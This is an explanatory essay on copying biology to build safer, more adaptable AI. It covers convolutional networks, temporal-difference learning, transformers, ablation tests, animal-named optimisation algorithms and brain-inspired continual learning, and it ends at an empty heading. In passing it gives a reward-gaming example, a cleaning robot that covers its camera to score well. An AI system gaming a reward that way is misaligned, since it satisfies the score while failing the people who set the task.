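# Biomimicry as a method for building safer and more adaptable AI systems

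## What does it mean to copy nature when building AI?

Biomimicry means solving a design problem by copying a structure, mechanism or process from living things. The usual example is Velcro. In the 1940s George de Mestral, a Swiss engineer, wondered why burrs clung to his dog, found that they ended in tiny hooks, and made a fastener that catches and releases in the same way. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from brains, immune systems, animal bodies and evolution, usually hoping to build systems that cope better with change or do less harm.

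Engineers tried to copy nature long before the word "biomimicry" existed. Leonardo da Vinci studied birds to design flying machines, though none of them flew. In the 1930s Otto Schmitt, an American biophysicist, built an electronic circuit that imitated the firing of a squid's nerves, and by the 1950s he was using "biomimetics" to mean engineering that starts from biology. Jack Steele, who worked at an Air Force base in Ohio, coined "bionics" in 1958 for nearly the same thing. After the 1970s television series *The Six Million Dollar Man* led people to associate "bionics" with artificial limbs and superhuman strength, English-speaking scientists largely stopped using the word. Janine Benyus popularized "biomimicry" with her 1997 book *Biomimicry: Innovation Inspired by Nature*, in which she asked designers to treat nature as a model, a mentor and a measure. Treating nature as a measure is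 the ambitious part, because it means judging an invention by an ecological standard as well as taking ideas from ecology. Many writers now use all these terms interchangeably.

### Form, mechanism and process

Engineers can copy a form or a mechanism from nature, and the difference matters. Japan's 500 Series bullet train copies only a form. Its nose is shaped like a kingfisher's beak, which improves its aerodynamics. Copying a mechanism means reproducing how parts interact to produce a result. The Eastgate Centre, an office block in Harare, keeps cool by moving air in a way its designers took from termite mounds, though the building doesn't look like a mound.

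*Towards Beneficial AI* (Polak, Niewiarowski, Huss et al., 2025) describes such borrowings with a scheme from design research that separates structure, behaviour and function. A burr's structure is a set of stiff hooks, its behaviour is to snag on fur and later let go, and its function is to carry a seed away from the parent plant. A successful copy reproduces enough of the structure and behaviour to deliver a useful function, though with Velcro the function changed from spreading seeds to closing jackets.

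An engineer can also copy the process that made an organism, rather than one of its finished parts. The obvious candidate is natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that help organisms leave more descendants become more common. Suppose some burdock plants have slightly better hooks than their neighbours and pass those hooks on. Their seeds travel further, more of them grow, and after enough generations most burdock has the better hooks. Natural selection favours fitness, which is biologists' term for success in leaving descendants. Health and good behaviour matter only as far as they affect fitness. Programmers imitate this process with evolutionary algorithms, search methods that vary candidate solutions, keep the better ones and repeat.

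In AI, most of the borrowing from nature involves artificial neural networks, which owe their name and early designs to neuroscience. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network may be able to translate text or recognise faces. The resulting rules are hard to read off because nobody wrote them by hand.

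Some networks control an agent, a system that acts, such as a robot or a game-playing program. An agent often learns from a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour. Good reward functions are hard to write. For example, if a cleaning robot scores higher when less dirt is visible to its camera, it can get the highest score by covering the camera.

### Three ways to copy a brain

"Copying the brain" can mean several different things. The standard reasons come from *Vision* (1982), in which the neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding a system that processes information requires explaining it at several levels. The computational level concerns what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level concerns the steps it follows and how it represents its information. The implementation level concerns its physical parts. An adding machine and a child with a pencil both add,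 and may both do it by carrying digits, but they have nothing physical in common. Marr thought it pointless to explain a system at the wrong level, such as trying to understand a piece of mathematical software through the transistors of the computer running it.

Copying the brain could mean any of three projects. One team could find out what problem part of the brain solves and then solve it by any means available, which is copying at the computational level. Another could reproduce the brain's method on ordinary chips, which is the algorithmic level. A third could simulate the neurons themselves, which is the implementation level. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of ways brain research might make AI safer, sorts current proposals along these lines. Working out what objectives the brain learns from belongs to the computational level. Building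 "digital twins" of the senses, models that reproduce how a real visual system responds, belongs to the algorithmic level. Detailed simulation of a whole brain belongs to the implementation level.

Mineault and colleagues expect whole-brain simulation to be many years off and very inefficient. But they also warn that nobody can yet forecast which properties of the brain matter for safety, so a team that copies only the task or the algorithm may leave out an important one. They recommend working on all the levels together, which is sensible advice for a funder but not much help to an engineer with one project.

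In the 1970s, Marr and Poggio argued in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms available. If that is right, the brain's methods are suited to neurons as well as to the task, and a method that works very well in neurons may work poorly in silicon.

Copying nature can mean copying a process, such as learning or evolution. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) added both as levels above Marr's, with evolution at the top. He argued that someone who knew how to evolve a learning machine could obtain one without understanding which algorithms it used or what it would end up learning. Poggio included his colleagues' objections alongside the proposal. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was simply another learning algorithm, which would place it on the algorithmic level.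 Keith Nishihara thought learning had a task, an algorithm and a mechanism of its own. These objections seem right about how to classify learning and evolution, but they don't refute Poggio's practical point. That point also raises a safety concern, because a builder who doesn't need to understand a machine to make it may end up with one that nobody understands.

### What the Wright brothers took from birds

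Marr himself used the comparison with flight, arguing that we cannot understand flight by studying only feathers, because we need aerodynamics to make sense of feathers. The history of the aeroplane supports his argument.

The Wright brothers, who in 1903 made the first controlled, powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine, copied little from birds. They used wings with a curved cross-section, which generate lift as air flows over them. They also copied a way to balance. Wilbur wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to right themselves after a gust by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers rigged their machines with wires that twisted the two wings in opposite directions, so that one side gained lift and the other lost it.

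The Wright brothers left out flapping and feathers. A bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward, but the Wrights used wings for lift and a petrol engine with two propellers for thrust. They added an upright rudder, which no bird has, because twisting the wings also tended to swing the nose the wrong way.

Watching birds could not show the Wright brothers which features to keep, so in 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested about two hundred model wings. Late in life, Orville doubted that they had learned anything from birds first. He said they worked out a principle and then watched birds to see whether the birds used it. His account is hard to reconcile with Wilbur's buzzards, and it is a warning that people can easily credit an invention to biology after the fact. Later builders replaced the twisting wing with hinged flaps, which kept the task, in Marr's terms, but changed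 the implementation.

The curved wing is an example of transfer, in which a mechanism copied from an organism gives a machine the same benefit. Resemblance alone doesn't establish transfer. For software, the closest equivalent to the Wrights' wind tunnel is often an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to measure how much it contributed. If a network performs no better with a brain-like component than without it, the test has shown no transfer.

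### What "safer" and "more adaptable" mean

"Safer" also needs defining, and the usual division of safety problems comes from researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments. In each, the agent learns from a visible reward function, and the researchers judge it by a hidden performance function. The paper sorts the problems into robustness and specification, and a 2018 DeepMind framework added assurance.

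A robust AI system keeps performing well when inputs or conditions differ from those in training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts more emphasis on staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. A delivery robot that stops in thick fog, for example, has failed at its job but may well have done the safe thing. Mineault and colleagues count such graceful failure as part of robustness, along with safe exploration and a system's ability to register its own uncertainty.

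Specification concerns whether the designers have asked for what they want. The robot with the covered camera is a specification failure, and it could be perfectly robust, covering its camera in every house it enters. Closely related is alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intend. (Despite the name, "bioalignment", which Northen and Wang (2026), in *Bioalignment*, use for a language model's preference for biological over synthetic solutions and try to increase by training, is a matter of a model's opinions about biology and involves no copying of a biological mechanism into the model.)

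Assurance is the ability to check that a system works as intended, by looking inside it or by monitoring what it does.

"More adaptable" means that a system can change its behaviour usefully when its task, its surroundings or its own body changes. For example, it may learn a new skill without losing old ones, or keep walking after breaking a leg. Adaptability overlaps with robustness, but a system can be robust without changing at all. Adaptability can also conflict with safety. An agent that keeps learning after its release is no longer exactly the one its makers tested, which makes assurance harder. If its goal is wrong, getting better at overcoming obstacles makes it more harmful. When judging proposals, Mineault and colleagues prefer those that improve safety without drastically increasing capability.

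### The case for copying, and some doubts

The simplest argument for the method is that living things already do what engineers want AI to do. Many animals handle situations unlike any they have met before. Mineault and colleagues argue that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they also explore fairly safely, grasp what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and cooperate. If those abilities come from the brain's architecture and learning methods, studying the brain might show how to build them. According to their survey, three areas of AI safety should benefit: models of the senses should help with robustness, knowledge of the brain's own objectives with specification, and neuroscientists' tools for probing brains with assurance. They also concede that many of these proposals are at an early stage and exist mainly as white papers, blog posts and short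 talks.

Polak and colleagues, two philosophers in Kraków and a philosopher and a biologist at the University of Akron, make a broader case. They begin with energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, partly because neurons fire only when needed and because memory sits close to where the brain uses it. American data centres, by comparison, consumed 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's electricity. They also think that AI research suffers from vague concepts, such as "artificial general intelligence", and that people too readily read human motives into machines that work quite differently. They argue that biology offers firmer ideas, and they favour symbiosis, in which two species live in close association for much of their lives, as nitrogen-fixing bacteria do with the plants that house them. "Symbiotic AI" would be a partner in such a relationship, rather than the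 servant described in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. John Huss, one of the Akron authors, goes further in a University of Akron press release, *Professors contribute to international research linking biomimicry, AI ethics and sustainability* (2025), arguing that alignment should extend to ecosystems and the health of the planet.

Polak and colleagues present an argument and report no experiment. Their point about energy is a good reason to study brains but has little to do with safety, since an energy-efficient machine can pursue the wrong goal just as easily as a wasteful one. Their point about symbiosis has a more serious problem, because biologists commonly count parasites as symbionts too. A tapeworm fits the paper's own description of two species interacting closely for much of their life cycle. Even a beneficial symbiosis can leave one partner dependent on the other. In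 the paper's example, the origin of complex cells, one microbe began living inside another, and the inner microbe's descendants can no longer live on their own. Someone has to decide which symbioses are good before copying any of them, and the standard has to come from outside biology. Polak and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they list how to tell helpful biological analogies from facile ones as an open question.

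Other critics think AI researchers have copied nature too narrowly. Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok (2025), in *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, complain that engineers take techniques from nature, such as swarm behaviour for steering drones, but ignore that organisms run on sunlight and decompose when they die. Nima Dehghani, a researcher who wants AI to draw on more of biology, observes that "bio-inspired" has mostly meant inspired by neurons.

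The human brain is an odd template for safety. Mineault and colleagues themselves point out that people wage war, favour their own kind and fall for manipulation, and that a faithful copy would do the same. Copying an admirable person would not settle the problem, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. The researchers therefore propose copying only robust perception and the capacity for cooperation. The Wrights also copied nature selectively, but they could measure a wing's lift in a wind tunnel. Cooperation is much harder to isolate, and no one yet knows whether it can be fully separated from favouritism.

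## How much of today's AI came from biology?

Artificial neural networks began as a theory of the human nervous system. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron as a switch that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such switches could do simple logic. Tomaso Poggio, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), says they were in a sense describing the first artificial neural network. Their work also influenced ordinary computers. John von Neumann's 49-page report on the design of the digital computer, written in 1945, cited only their paper, as The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out.

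An idea can start in biology and end up as ordinary engineering, so a technique's origin doesn't show whether its biological part still has any effect.

### From a cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

The best-known AI design borrowed from biology is the convolutional network, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s. It goes back to the late 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting shapes onto a screen. Some neurons, which they named simple cells, fired only for a line or edge at a certain angle in a certain spot. Others, which they named complex cells, also responded to a certain angle but kept firing if the line moved slightly. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at neighbouring spots, and fires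 when any of them does.

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned that proposal into a program, the neocognitron, in 1980. It is a clear case of neuroscience influencing AI. Each unit in the first layer detected a small pattern in its own patch of the image. Units in the next layer fired if any nearby unit had detected a given pattern, so a small shift in the image made little difference. Fukushima stacked several such pairs of layers so that the network could combine edges into corners, and corners into whole characters.

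But Fukushima also gave the same weights to every unit that detected the same pattern, an arrangement Hubel and Wiesel had not found. Whatever the network learned in one corner of the image therefore applied everywhere. A computer can keep weights equal by copying numbers, but the brain has no known way to do this for distant connections.

In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept the small patches and the shared weights but trained the network with backpropagation, a method that passes the error backwards from the output to work out how much each weight contributed to it. Francis Crick, by then a neuroscientist, objected that year that real neurons show no sign of learning this way. The Bell Labs network read handwritten postcodes and got about 5% of its test digits wrong. It had 64,660 connections, but because many of them shared weights, it had only 9,760 separate weights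 to learn. Sliding one small detector across a whole image is a mathematical operation called convolution, which is why these are called convolutional networks.

LeCun also ran a comparison in *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989) that helps show which parts mattered. He trained several small networks on 320 digits and tested them on 160 others. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), in which every unit took input from the whole image, got 87% right. A network with two hidden layers, in which each unit took input from only a small patch, as Hubel and Wiesel's cells do, got 88.5%, or two or three more digits. Sharing weights in one layer raised the score to 94%, and sharing them in both raised it to 98.4%.

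Most of the gain therefore came from the least biological part, sharing one detector among many units, which only a computer can do. This sharing still depends on the layout that biology supplied, because units can share a small detector only if each looks at a small patch. The cortex also repeats similar edge detectors across the visual field, even if each has to develop on its own.

Convolutional networks became famous in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto entered one in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. After that, AI began to influence neuroscience in turn, as researchers used these networks to model the visual system. Benjamin Cowley and his colleagues, for example, trained large AI models to predict how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to pictures, then shrank the models to about a thousandth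 of their original size to see how they worked (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 2026). Using the small models, the team found a group of neurons that respond strongly to dots.

A model can predict brain activity without working like a brain. Researchers at York University in Canada reversed the usual test by measuring how well neural activity predicts the internal features of vision models. Neural activity failed to predict many of those features, according to an Arabic report in Al Bayan, *دراسة تكشف اختلاف معالجة الذكاء الاصطناعي للمعلومات البصرية عن الدماغ البشري*.

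### From conditioned animals to temporal-difference learning

AI's other classic borrowing came from psychologists who studied how animals learn to expect things. In the 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant an electric shock was coming. He then added a light to the noise before each shock. When he later showed the light alone, the rats hardly feared it, though it had come before many shocks. They already expected the shock from the noise, so they learned nothing new from the light.

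Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula in 1972. In simplified form it is

ΔV = α(λ − V)

where V is how strongly the animal expects the outcome given all the cues present, λ is the outcome that actually arrives, and α sets the speed of learning. The animal learns from the gap between the two. If the noise already predicts the shock perfectly, the gap is zero and the light gains nothing.

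The formula treats each trial as a single event, but animals and machines both live through time. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, at the University of Massachusetts, spent the late 1970s and 1980s extending it to a stream of moments, and Sutton gave the general method in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). A temporal-difference learner compares its forecast now with its forecast a moment later, plus any reward received in between:

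δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V is the learner's estimate of total future reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, and the estimate rises to 70% after the next roll. With no reward yet and γ set to 1, the error δ is 0.2. The program then raises its estimate for the earlier position a little, without waiting for the game to end.

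At this stage ideas passed from psychology to AI, but AI had other sources too. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s already adjusted the score of one position towards the score of a later one, and Samuel did not base this method on animal learning.

The connection to neuroscience came later. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded monkeys' dopamine neurons, cells that release a chemical involved in motivation and learning. At first the neurons fired when the monkey received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If Schultz then withheld the juice, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised the pattern as the temporal-difference error, and the three published the argument in 1997. A theory that had moved from psychology into computer science now explained a measurement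 in the brain. Something similar happened in 2020, when researchers at DeepMind and Harvard found signs of a newer AI method in the dopamine neurons of mice. In that method, a program learns the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average.

The learning rule in DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program is older than the finding that dopamine in the brain seems to work in a similar way, although people often tell the story the other way round. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research non-profit Convergent Research, for example, writes in Asterisk that the program was partly a digital echo of dopamine-based learning and of the brain's replay of memories. The dopamine finding encouraged AI researchers, since a method that the brain also seems to use is probably worth pursuing. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) examined several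 such histories and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

### The transformer and the bitter lesson

Most large language models rely on the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a way to translate text. Language networks had mostly read one word at a time, carrying a running summary forward, somewhat as a listener does. A transformer takes in a whole passage at once. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key, turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions:

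Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Softmax produces the proportions, and d is the length of a key. In "the dog dropped the ball because it was wet", a trained transformer may draw heavily on "ball" when processing "it".

The transformer's design owed more to hardware than to neurons. It lets chips process all the words in parallel, which makes training much faster. The word "attention" is also misleading, because the mechanism came from translation researchers who, in 2014, wanted to avoid squeezing a long sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* (Bavaresco, 2026) argues against describing generative models in the vocabulary of neuroscience and cognitive science at all. The Transmitter notes that transformers, unlike brains, lack internal dynamics and cannot tell time. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist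 who champions brain-inspired AI, calls the transformer almost a counter-example to his own case. More broadly, *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) finds that many modern advances have no clear parallel in biological computing.

Some neuroscientists have found similarities between transformers and the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. These findings may prove interesting for the study of the hippocampus, but they came years too late to have influenced the transformer's design. Orville Wright similarly said that he noticed some things about how birds fly only after he knew what to look for.

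In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that over seventy years, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs and been outperformed by general methods that could use more computation. Chess programs full of human strategy lost to massive search, and speech recognisers built on knowledge of the vocal tract lost to statistical methods. He thought the lesson bitter because built-in knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the researcher who added it.

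Something similar but milder later happened to convolutional networks. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Google researchers cut pictures into squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words, leaving out most of the structure that convolutional networks had taken from the visual cortex. The transformer did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The structure taken from biology had been a substitute for data, so it is still valuable when data are scarce.

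Sutton was objecting to built-in detail, however, and ideas from biology aren't always detailed. Temporal-difference learning came from animal psychology and is the kind of general method he recommends. He also acknowledges that convolution remained useful in computer vision when more elaborate ideas failed. On this reading, the bitter lesson applies much more to copying the brain's wiring than to copying a simple principle of learning.

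Marblestone accepts the lesson but thinks it covers only part of AI. He divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and its training signals, which score the system's output. In his view, researchers have largely mastered the first two but underexplored training signals. Studying the brain may help a great deal there, since evolution has given animals many specific innate rewards. This is a good reply, because more computation cannot determine what a system should learn. But engineers have also invented training signals without needing neuroscience. They now train language models on people's ratings of their answers and on whether code passes its tests. Experiments will have to show whether the brain's signals would work better.

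### Counting citations

Histories like these depend on which cases the historian picks. An alternative is to count citations. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) did this for AI as a whole and found that the field relied less and less on psychology and cognitive science.

Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, published a citation analysis of the link between neuroscience and AI in October 2026. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), he concludes that the link is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Most of what neuroscience gets from AI is tools, such as software for analysing recordings, while much of what it passes to AI is classical concepts. Duarte writes that the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes surprisingly little to neuroscience, though,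 like Mineault and colleagues, he notes that the brain is still the only known example of fully general intelligence.

Two commentaries listed alongside his article in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section object that this understates neuroscience's influence. One argues that citations miss the ideas people bring with them when they change fields. This seems right, since Demis Hassabis took a doctorate in neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind, and reference lists don't record the ideas he brought with him. The other points out that the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, and that some design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. This is weaker evidence, because AI researchers publish far more papers every year, so the number can rise while the share falls, and a parallel can arise without borrowing.

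Citation counts can also exaggerate biology's influence on AI. The Picower Institute, a neuroscience centre at MIT, has listed its 25 papers most cited by AI-related work. They include studies of how the hippocampus replays memories and how the brain rewires itself with experience, and one of the institute's researchers says that many of AI's big ideas came from neuroscience. But the list also includes statistical methods for analysing neural activity, which are useful to engineers though not based on how the brain works. And an AI paper may cite a study of replay in its introduction even though its method would have been the same without that study.

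A speaker at a US National Academies workshop drew a distinction that matters more to funders, between ideas from neuroscience, which AI researchers can try cheaply just by writing some code, and experiments on brains, which are expensive. The speaker asked why these experiments had helped so little with large AI models. He or she had worked on MICrONS, a government-backed project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex partly in the hope of improving machine learning, and asked why it had not had a bigger impact on AI.

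In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with The Transmitter, David Sussillo describes neuroscience and AI as diverging. Sussillo is a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. He says AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. This fits Duarte's findings, but Sussillo's forecast is hard to disprove because it has no date.

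### Did the biology do the work?

History and citations can't show whether a biological component improves a particular system, so researchers have to run an ablation, which means retraining the system without the component. But removing a component usually makes the system smaller, and a smaller system may do worse for that reason. A better test is to replace the component with an ordinary one of the same size and give both versions the same data, computing time and tuning effort. The biology probably helps if the brain-like version wins repeatedly, but if the two tie, the benefit comes from something they share.

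Researchers at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in June 2025 and said that the brain had inspired its design. Brain regions work at different speeds, with slower ones guiding faster ones, so the model has two linked modules, a slow one for abstract planning and a fast one for detail. It has 27 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading language model, and they trained it on about a thousand examples per task. They reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. They also reported that activity was more varied in the slow module than in the fast one, just as it is more varied in higher regions of the mouse cortex than in lower ones.

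ARC Prize, the non-profit that maintains the puzzles, tested the model that August. It scored 32% on puzzles its makers had not seen, which was lower than the published figure but still impressive for its size. ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, which came within about five percentage points of the original even though nobody had tuned it for the task. Most of the performance came from a feature that had received much less attention, an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in so that the model can improve it. Adding a single round of this refinement raised the score by 13 points. The model had also trained on the example grids from the puzzles it would be tested on, and it kept most of its score when ARC Prize trained it on those alone.

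In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal went further and dropped the biological argument. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single small network, with about 7 million weights, that repeatedly revises an answer and some working notes. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved 87.4% of a set of very hard sudoku puzzles, against 55% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The sudoku score fell to 82.4% when she put back two separate networks, and to 56.5% when she put back the older model's training shortcut, which its makers had defended partly as closer to how the brain learns.

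In this case the two-speed hierarchy contributed little, and the brain-like shortcut did harm. Slow and fast rhythms may still be useful to brains, or in a different machine. Thinking about the brain may also have led Sapient's researchers to a good idea, building a model that loops, for the wrong reason, but no ablation can test whether it did.

### Wolves, bats and fireflies

Some biologically inspired methods have no biological part to remove. Optimisation algorithms search for the best solution to a problem, such as the cheapest delivery route or the strongest shape for a beam, and since the 1990s researchers have named hundreds of them after animals. James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced an early one, particle swarm optimisation, in 1995, drawing on flocking birds. Each "particle" is a candidate solution that moves through the space of possible solutions. At each step it keeps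 some of its previous motion and is pulled towards the best point it has found and the best point its neighbours have found, with some randomness in both pulls.

In *Grey Wolf, Firefly and Bat Algorithms* (2020), Christian Camacho-Villalón, Marco Dorigo and Thomas Stützle of the Free University of Brussels examined three popular later algorithms inspired by animals. Dorigo had himself invented an algorithm based on ants. The researchers rewrote each algorithm in neutral mathematical terms and compared its components with existing methods. In the grey wolf algorithm, the pack's three leaders, called alpha, beta and delta, are the three best solutions so far, and every other solution moves towards a mixture of them. Fireflies flying towards brighter fireflies are solutions moving towards better solutions. The bats' calls are random numbers that scale each step. The researchers found that all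 three algorithms were variants of particle swarm optimisation and contained nothing new. In a longer paper, they came to the same conclusion about algorithms named after whales, moths and antlions.

The names did practical harm. A researcher who wants to know whether the bat algorithm improves on the firefly algorithm first has to restate both without the animal terms. Researchers also often tested their own algorithms against weak rivals. Peifeng Niu and colleagues showed in 2019 that the grey wolf algorithm does well when the best solution lies at zero and gets worse as the solution moves away from it. Many standard test problems have their answer at zero, and the algorithm looked effective on those because its equations already pulled the search towards zero.

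## Can AI keep learning if it copies how brains store memories?

Research on memory has borrowed more from animals than the wolf and bat algorithms, which borrowed little except names. Someone who learns Spanish at forty can still ride a bicycle, but a neural network trained on one task and then another usually forgets how to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and several teams have tried to prevent it by copying how brains retain what they have learned.

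### Why networks forget

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error on the current data. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on cows and horses. Training changes some of the weights it used for cats because different values work better for cows. The new data contains no cats, so the measured error doesn't include any new mistakes on cats.

Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, point out that the same network can learn many tasks if its training mixes them together, so a lack of room doesn't explain why it forgets. A simple remedy is to keep the old data and train on old and new together. This works, but the store of data keeps growing, and privacy rules may forbid keeping some of it. Retraining a large language model may also cost millions of dollars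 in computation each time, according to Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. A method copied from the brain is useful to an engineer if it gets nearly the same results at a lower cost.

### Protecting the important connections

When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow stronger, and the tiny spines they sit on get bigger. These spines stay enlarged for months, even while the mouse learns other things. If experimenters selectively erase them, the mouse loses the skill. Neuroscientists call this stabilising of particular connections synaptic consolidation.

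Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, built a similar mechanism at DeepMind and named it elastic weight consolidation. After the network has learned task A, the method estimates how much each weight matters to that task. While the network learns task B, a penalty then holds the important weights near their old values. The quantity that training tries to minimise becomes

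L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) · F · (change in weight)²

where L_B is the error on the new task, λ sets how much the old task counts, and the sum runs over all the weights. F measures a weight's importance. To estimate it, the computer runs the network on task A, works out how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the probability of each answer, and averages the squares of those effects.

With λ = 1, moving a weight by 1 adds a penalty of 5 if its F is 10, but only 0.05 if its F is 0.1. The penalty acts like a spring that is stiffer for weights with a higher F. Suppose task B on its own would move a weight by 1, and its error rises as ½(distance from that point)². The sum of that error and the penalty is lowest when the weight moves by 1/(1 + F), which is about 0.09 for the important weight (F = 10) and 0.91 for the unimportant one (F = 0.1). This can work because a large network can usually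 perform task A well with many different weight settings, and some of them are likely to suit task B too.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits, making each new task by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks as it learned new ones. They also tried a penalty that protected every weight equally, which is close to the kind of matched comparison that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did badly on. The equal penalty preserved much of the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly. Only the version that protected some weights more than others did both, so the selective protection contributed to the result.

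That is good evidence for selective protection, which brains also seem to use, but weaker evidence that anyone needed to study brains to find it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also derive the penalty from Bayes' rule, by treating what the network learned from task A as the prior belief about the weights when task B begins. A statistician could have arrived at the same formula without knowing any neuroscience.

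They then had an agent learn ten Atari games in turn, returning to games it had already played. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without the penalty, the agent never learned to play more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. With the penalty, it learned several games but scored lower than ten separate networks trained on one game each. One likely reason is that F is only an estimate. When the team added noise to weights that were irrelevant according to F, the agent still played Breakout worse.

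Loke, Quadri and colleagues at EPFL confirmed in their 2025 replication, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits and slightly slows the learning of new tasks. But these tests are easy because the ten possible answers never change.

### Replaying the past

The other main idea that AI researchers have borrowed comes from the hippocampus. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals have two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus records an episode after one or a few exposures, while the neocortex slowly learns what many episodes have in common. During sleep the hippocampus replays recent episodes, and the cortex gradually integrates them with existing knowledge. The theory drew heavily on work with artificial networks, whose catastrophic forgetting helped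 explain why a brain would need two systems.

DeepMind's Atari agent used something similar, called experience replay. Consecutive frames of a game look nearly alike, so an agent that learned from them in order would keep adjusting itself to the latest scene. Instead, the agent saved its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' version stored 500,000 experiences and trained on 32 of them after every four steps of play. DeepMind described experience replay as biologically inspired, but Long-Ji Lin had published it in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton's well-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats.

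Experience replay is the plain remedy of storing old data and training on them again. A brain probably can't store every pixel of what it sees, and human memories are far from exact. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore studied generative replay, in which a second network learns to produce imitations of the old data and the main network trains on those. With handwritten digits, even one imitation for every 128 new images was enough to beat all the methods without replay when the network had to tell every digit apart. Blurry imitations did nearly as well as good ones, probably because a network needs much less training to retain something than to learn it from scratch. When the team wiped the network before each new task, a few poor imitations were no longer enough.

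Generative replay failed on photographs, however, because the imitations were too poor. The team responded with four changes based on the brain:

- They merged the generator into the main network, using connections that run backwards from its top layers, because the hippocampus sits at the top of the brain's processing hierarchy.
- They let the network choose which class of thing to replay, much as people can choose what to recall.
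- They switched off a different set of units in the generator for each class, because brains process things differently in different contexts.
- They replayed the network's internal features instead of whole pictures, because the brain doesn't seem to send memories all the way back to the retina.

The researchers also added a technique from machine learning, labelling each imitation with a spread of probabilities rather than a single answer. When they removed the components one at a time, they found that replaying internal features mattered most. Merging the two networks, the change based most directly on anatomy, hardly affected accuracy, but it removed the need for a separate generator. The benefit of internal replay can also be explained without biology, since a short list of features is easier to imitate than a photograph.

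### Replay against stored pictures

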